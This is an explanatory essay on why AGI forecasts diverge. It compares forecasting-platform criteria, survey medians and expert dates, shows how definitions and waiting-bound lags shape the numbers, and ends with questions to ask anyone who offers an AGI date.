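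Other groups give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the previous year's survey had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The project calls this "human-level machine intelligence", but its definition leaves out the physical tasks that Grace and colleagues include. The 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 is therefore partly due to the restriction to cognitive tasks, and partly due to who answered. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI describes the survey participants as junior AI professionals who worry about horrible consequences, though it admits that this is an oversimplification.

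Their forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate. This counts only a fairly small amount in their favour, because two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree completely about how far a system with those scores is from doing every cognitive task.

Definitions can't explain all of the spread in forecasts. The institute's panel expected that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success, on METR's measure of time horizons. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI that could fully automate coding by about mid-2028, and he thought it would need a horizon of a working year, about 2,000 hours, at the same success rate. He therefore expected a horizon 250 times as long, a year or two sooner. Both forecasts use the same measure, so this is a very large disagreement about AI itself. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions account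 for only some of the disagreement. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### A model Ferrari and an Atari game

Forecasting platforms publish detailed criteria for resolving each question, which removes much of the vagueness. Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one.

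Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the second question on a market that uses play money, sets out the criteria in full. A single system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robot hardware
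- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large exam set, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or report on its progress with the car. A set of separate programs, one for each part, would not qualify.

The weakly general question doesn't require a robot. The system must pass a typed Turing test and a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, within 100 hours of play. Its training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT papers. A model trained on much of the public internet has almost certainly seen more than that, so a system that can prove new theorems could still fail to qualify.

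This may be why the weakly general date has not come steadily closer as AI improved. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027 when 1,675 people had answered. By June 2026 it had slipped to June 2028, and then it came forward by nearly ten months. Some forecasters were probably predicting when someone would bother to run the tests, or how strictly the judges would read the rules.

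The forecast date for the general system with the robot moved much more. Metaculus's June forecast was February 2033, so the date came forward by 27 months while the broad requirements stayed the same. This change mostly reflects new beliefs about AI, though the group of forecasters may also have changed a little.

The two medians differ by just over three years, which is a rough estimate of how much time the robot, the harder Turing test and the programming add. The estimate is rough because neither question covers what many people mean by AGI. A system could assemble the Ferrari and pass the exams but be unable to do AI research or remember yesterday's instructions. Someone who quotes November 2030 as "the forecast for AGI" is using neither the AI-research definition nor the human-like one.

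Manifold's version has the same criteria but has shown an expected date of 2036, six years after Metaculus' median. Much of that difference may arise because an expected date is a mean, and a few very late possibilities make a mean much later but hardly affect a median. On Metaculus, a quarter of the probability lies after October 2036, so its mean would also be well after 2030.

### When one definition contains another

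If every system that meets definition B also meets definition A, then B can't be more likely than A by any date. Writing $T_A$ and $T_B$ for the dates at which the two are first met,

$$P(T_B\le t)\le P(T_A\le t)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The median date for B can't be earlier than the median date for A, because every future in which B has happened by a given year is also one in which A has. There may be other futures in which only A has happened by then.

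One definition of AGI might require all human mental abilities and a capable body, while another requires only the mental abilities. Any system that meets the first also meets the second, so someone who gives the first a 40% chance of being met by 2035 must give the second at least 40%. Giving it 30% would be a logical mistake, which they could correct without learning anything about AI.

The 2023 survey breaks this rule in two places. High-level machine intelligence includes full automation of labor but is forecast to arrive earlier. It also includes solving long-standing problems in mathematics, since people sometimes do that, and have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Yet the researchers put mathematics 27 years away and high-level machine intelligence only 24. The three-year difference is small, but again in the wrong direction. These forecasters were experts in AI, and the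 mistakes suggest that they reacted to each phrase separately instead of using one consistent picture of the future.

The rule doesn't determine whether the AI-research or the human-like definition will be met first, because it's possible to meet either one without meeting the other. A typical person can't do AI research, and the hypothetical system Q can do it but can't learn a filing system. Only evidence about AI can settle the order.

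The rule does apply at higher levels of ability. Shane Legg's full AGI includes AI research, so it cannot arrive before AI that matches the best human researchers. His minimal AGI has no such constraint, so someone who expected a breakthrough in lasting memory next year but slow progress in research judgment could reasonably forecast that minimal AGI will come first.

### Three people asked for one date

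Ines and Tom both give 2027 as their median date for a superhuman AI researcher. Ines thinks AI will have the full range of human mental abilities a year later, because the AI researchers will quickly supply whatever is missing. Tom thinks that will take eight years. Both expect it to take another five years before a robot can cope in a stranger's home. Priya has the same beliefs as Ines.

| | Superhuman AI researcher | Full range of human mental abilities | Robot that copes in a stranger's home |
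|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Priya | 2027 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Tom | 2027 | 2035 | 2040 |

A journalist asks Ines, Tom and Priya when AGI will arrive. Ines defines AGI as AI that can automate AI research, and says 2027. Tom thinks AGI means having human mental abilities, and says 2035. Priya thinks it also needs a body, and says 2033.

Ines and Priya agree completely about AI, while Tom differs from Priya by seven years on both of the later events. Anyone who saw only those three numbers would conclude instead that Priya and Tom nearly agree and that Ines is much more optimistic than both. If Tom had used Ines's definition, he would have said 2027, and nobody would have noticed that he and Ines disagree.

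Ines's and Tom's forecasts are eight years apart, and how much of that gap comes from their definitions depends on who switches. If Ines switches to Tom's definition, her answer moves from 2027 to 2028, which leaves seven years of disagreement about AI. If Tom switches to hers, his answer moves from 2035 to 2027, and the gap disappears. There is no single correct split here, so the practical solution is to ask both people for a date under each definition.

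Real forecasters are unsure about both the starting date and the lag, so their median date for broad ability may not equal their median date for the AI researcher plus their median lag. Still, the disagreement between Ines and Tom is a good simplification of one that divides real forecasters.

### How long the missing abilities would take

People on Ines's side point out that most of what AI lacks is a problem in AI research. Human researchers are already trying to build lasting memory, better perception and the ability to learn from fewer examples. A company with a superhuman AI researcher could run many thousands of copies around the clock on those problems, and each success would make the copies better at the next one. On this view, the lag is the time the copies would need to solve them all.

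People on Tom's side think that part of the list can't be hurried. The dispute can be put in a simple formula:

$$\text{lag}=\frac{w}{s}+d$$

Here $w$ is the number of years human researchers would spend on thinking, coding and other work that AI can speed up, $s$ is how many times faster AI does that work, and $d$ is the number of years spent waiting for things AI can't speed up. Suppose people would need ten years in all, and AI works 100 times as fast. Ines's lag of one year is right if about 0.9 years of the ten are spent waiting, and Tom's lag of eight years is right if about eight are. Making the AI 1,000 times as fast would barely shorten Tom's lag, because almost no working time is left to save.

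The important factor is therefore how much of the work consists of waiting, which depends on the ability. A researcher can use a computer to test a new method of storing memories, often within days. A robot learning about cups has to drop real ones, unless a simulator is good enough.

$d$ isn't entirely fixed either, because good researchers waste fewer experiments and can run many at once. Running trials in parallel helps when the difficulty is collecting enough data, as with robots folding towels, but not when a single trial takes years.

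Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best-known recent case for delay in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks.

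They think it might be possible to shorten the delay, and that anyone who notices that trials are slow should ask whether they could be faster, for instance by doing more of the testing in computer simulations. They also think that some resistance to AI holds back progress, and give the example of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as both transformative and normal.

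Most of this argument concerns the effects of AI, not its abilities. A country that bans AI lawyers delays the automation of legal work but doesn't make the AI any worse at law. The ban could therefore move the forecast date by years if AGI is defined by economic growth or by jobs actually automated, but it doesn't matter if AGI is defined by what a system *can* do. Institutions also affect ability indirectly, because an AI that hospitals don't use can't learn from their patients.

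Kapoor and colleagues also see "a growing chasm" between AI's ability on tasks with easily checked answers and its ability on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. The recent run of AI proofs fits their view reasonably well, since a computer can check a proof.

That evidence bears more on when AI will surpass human researchers than on what happens afterwards, so it casts doubt on the 2027 date that Ines and Tom share. It is also less decisive than it seems, because the leading AI conferences reject most papers by people. A fairer test would give human researchers the same problems and time, and would not tell reviewers who wrote each paper. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, and a rising acceptance rate would be a good sign that the chasm is closing.

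The time needed to build robots can also delay the forecast date. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, imagine that robots become able to do most manual work within a few years. Demand would be nearly unlimited, since billions of people do physical work, but a company can't copy a robot the way it copies software. If factories made 100,000 such robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, building 100 million would still take about ten years, and the United States alone has more than 160 million workers. This would greatly delay the date under a definition that requires robots to have taken over most physical work, but not under one that a single robot can satisfy, such as the coffee test.

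Forecasters are very unsure about lags of this kind. On Metaculus, their median estimate of the time from a weakly general AI to a superintelligent one is 28 months, but they give a 25% chance that it takes less than about eight months and a 25% chance that it takes more than 117 months (nearly ten years). Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can assemble the model Ferrari. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and the forecasters were not all the same people, but anyone who accepts both dates has to explain why a superintelligence would exist for ten months before any system could assemble the model car.

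The researchers surveyed in 2023 leaned towards expecting slow change. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty. Even so, they gave the general argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. Their answers had barely changed since 2016 and came before anyone had measured AI speeding up AI research.

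A short lag seems quite plausible for definitions that cover only mental abilities, because the most obvious gap, lasting memory, is a software problem that a laboratory can work on with computers alone. It seems much less plausible for definitions that require household robots or a transformed economy. Ines could therefore be right about the full range of mental abilities but much too optimistic about the robot, so estimating a single lag for "everything else" is probably a mistake.

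### The dates side by side

The table lists each forecaster's date next to the event it refers to. Unless otherwise noted, the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening by that date.

| What has to happen | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats a team of the world's best AI researchers | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Typed conversation, school mathematics and an Atari game | Metaculus, second half of 2026 | September 2027 |
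| Every mental task that people can typically do | Shane Legg, September 2026 | 2028 |
| All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years away |
| Better than people at every cognitive task | Respondents to the AI Futures Project survey for 2025 | 2030 |
| Conversation, exams, programming and a model car | Metaculus, second half of 2026 | November 2030 |
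| Full automation | Ege Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 |
| Better than top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2050 if it happens before 2100, or about 2057 without that condition |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2116 |

Forecast dates seem to depend at least as much on who makes the forecast as on the definition, and stricter definitions don't always have later dates. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would, almost by definition, also beat experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, and at far less than the institute's limit of five times the human cost. The easier target should therefore come first, but its date is later, even though the panel that gave it had seen more than two years of further progress.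 The panel must have been much more pessimistic about AI than the researchers of 2023, or have thought harder about the question. At the other end of the table, Legg, Hassabis and the AI Futures Project all follow the leading AI companies closely, and all expect their different events within about three years.

Some questions to put to anyone who offers a date for AGI:

- What exactly has to happen, and who decides that it has? The Metaculus question about general AI can resolve on a credible statement by the developer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's on a majority of its own panel.
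- Does the system need a body, and if so, is one successful robot enough?
- Does the date refer to what AI can do, or to what people are using it for?
- Is the date a median, a mean or the most likely year, and does it assume that AGI will arrive at all?
- Does the forecast allow for governments or companies slowing things down?
- When will AI be better than people at AI research, and how long after that will it be able to do everything else? Someone who answers both parts has given a more useful forecast than any single date for AGI.
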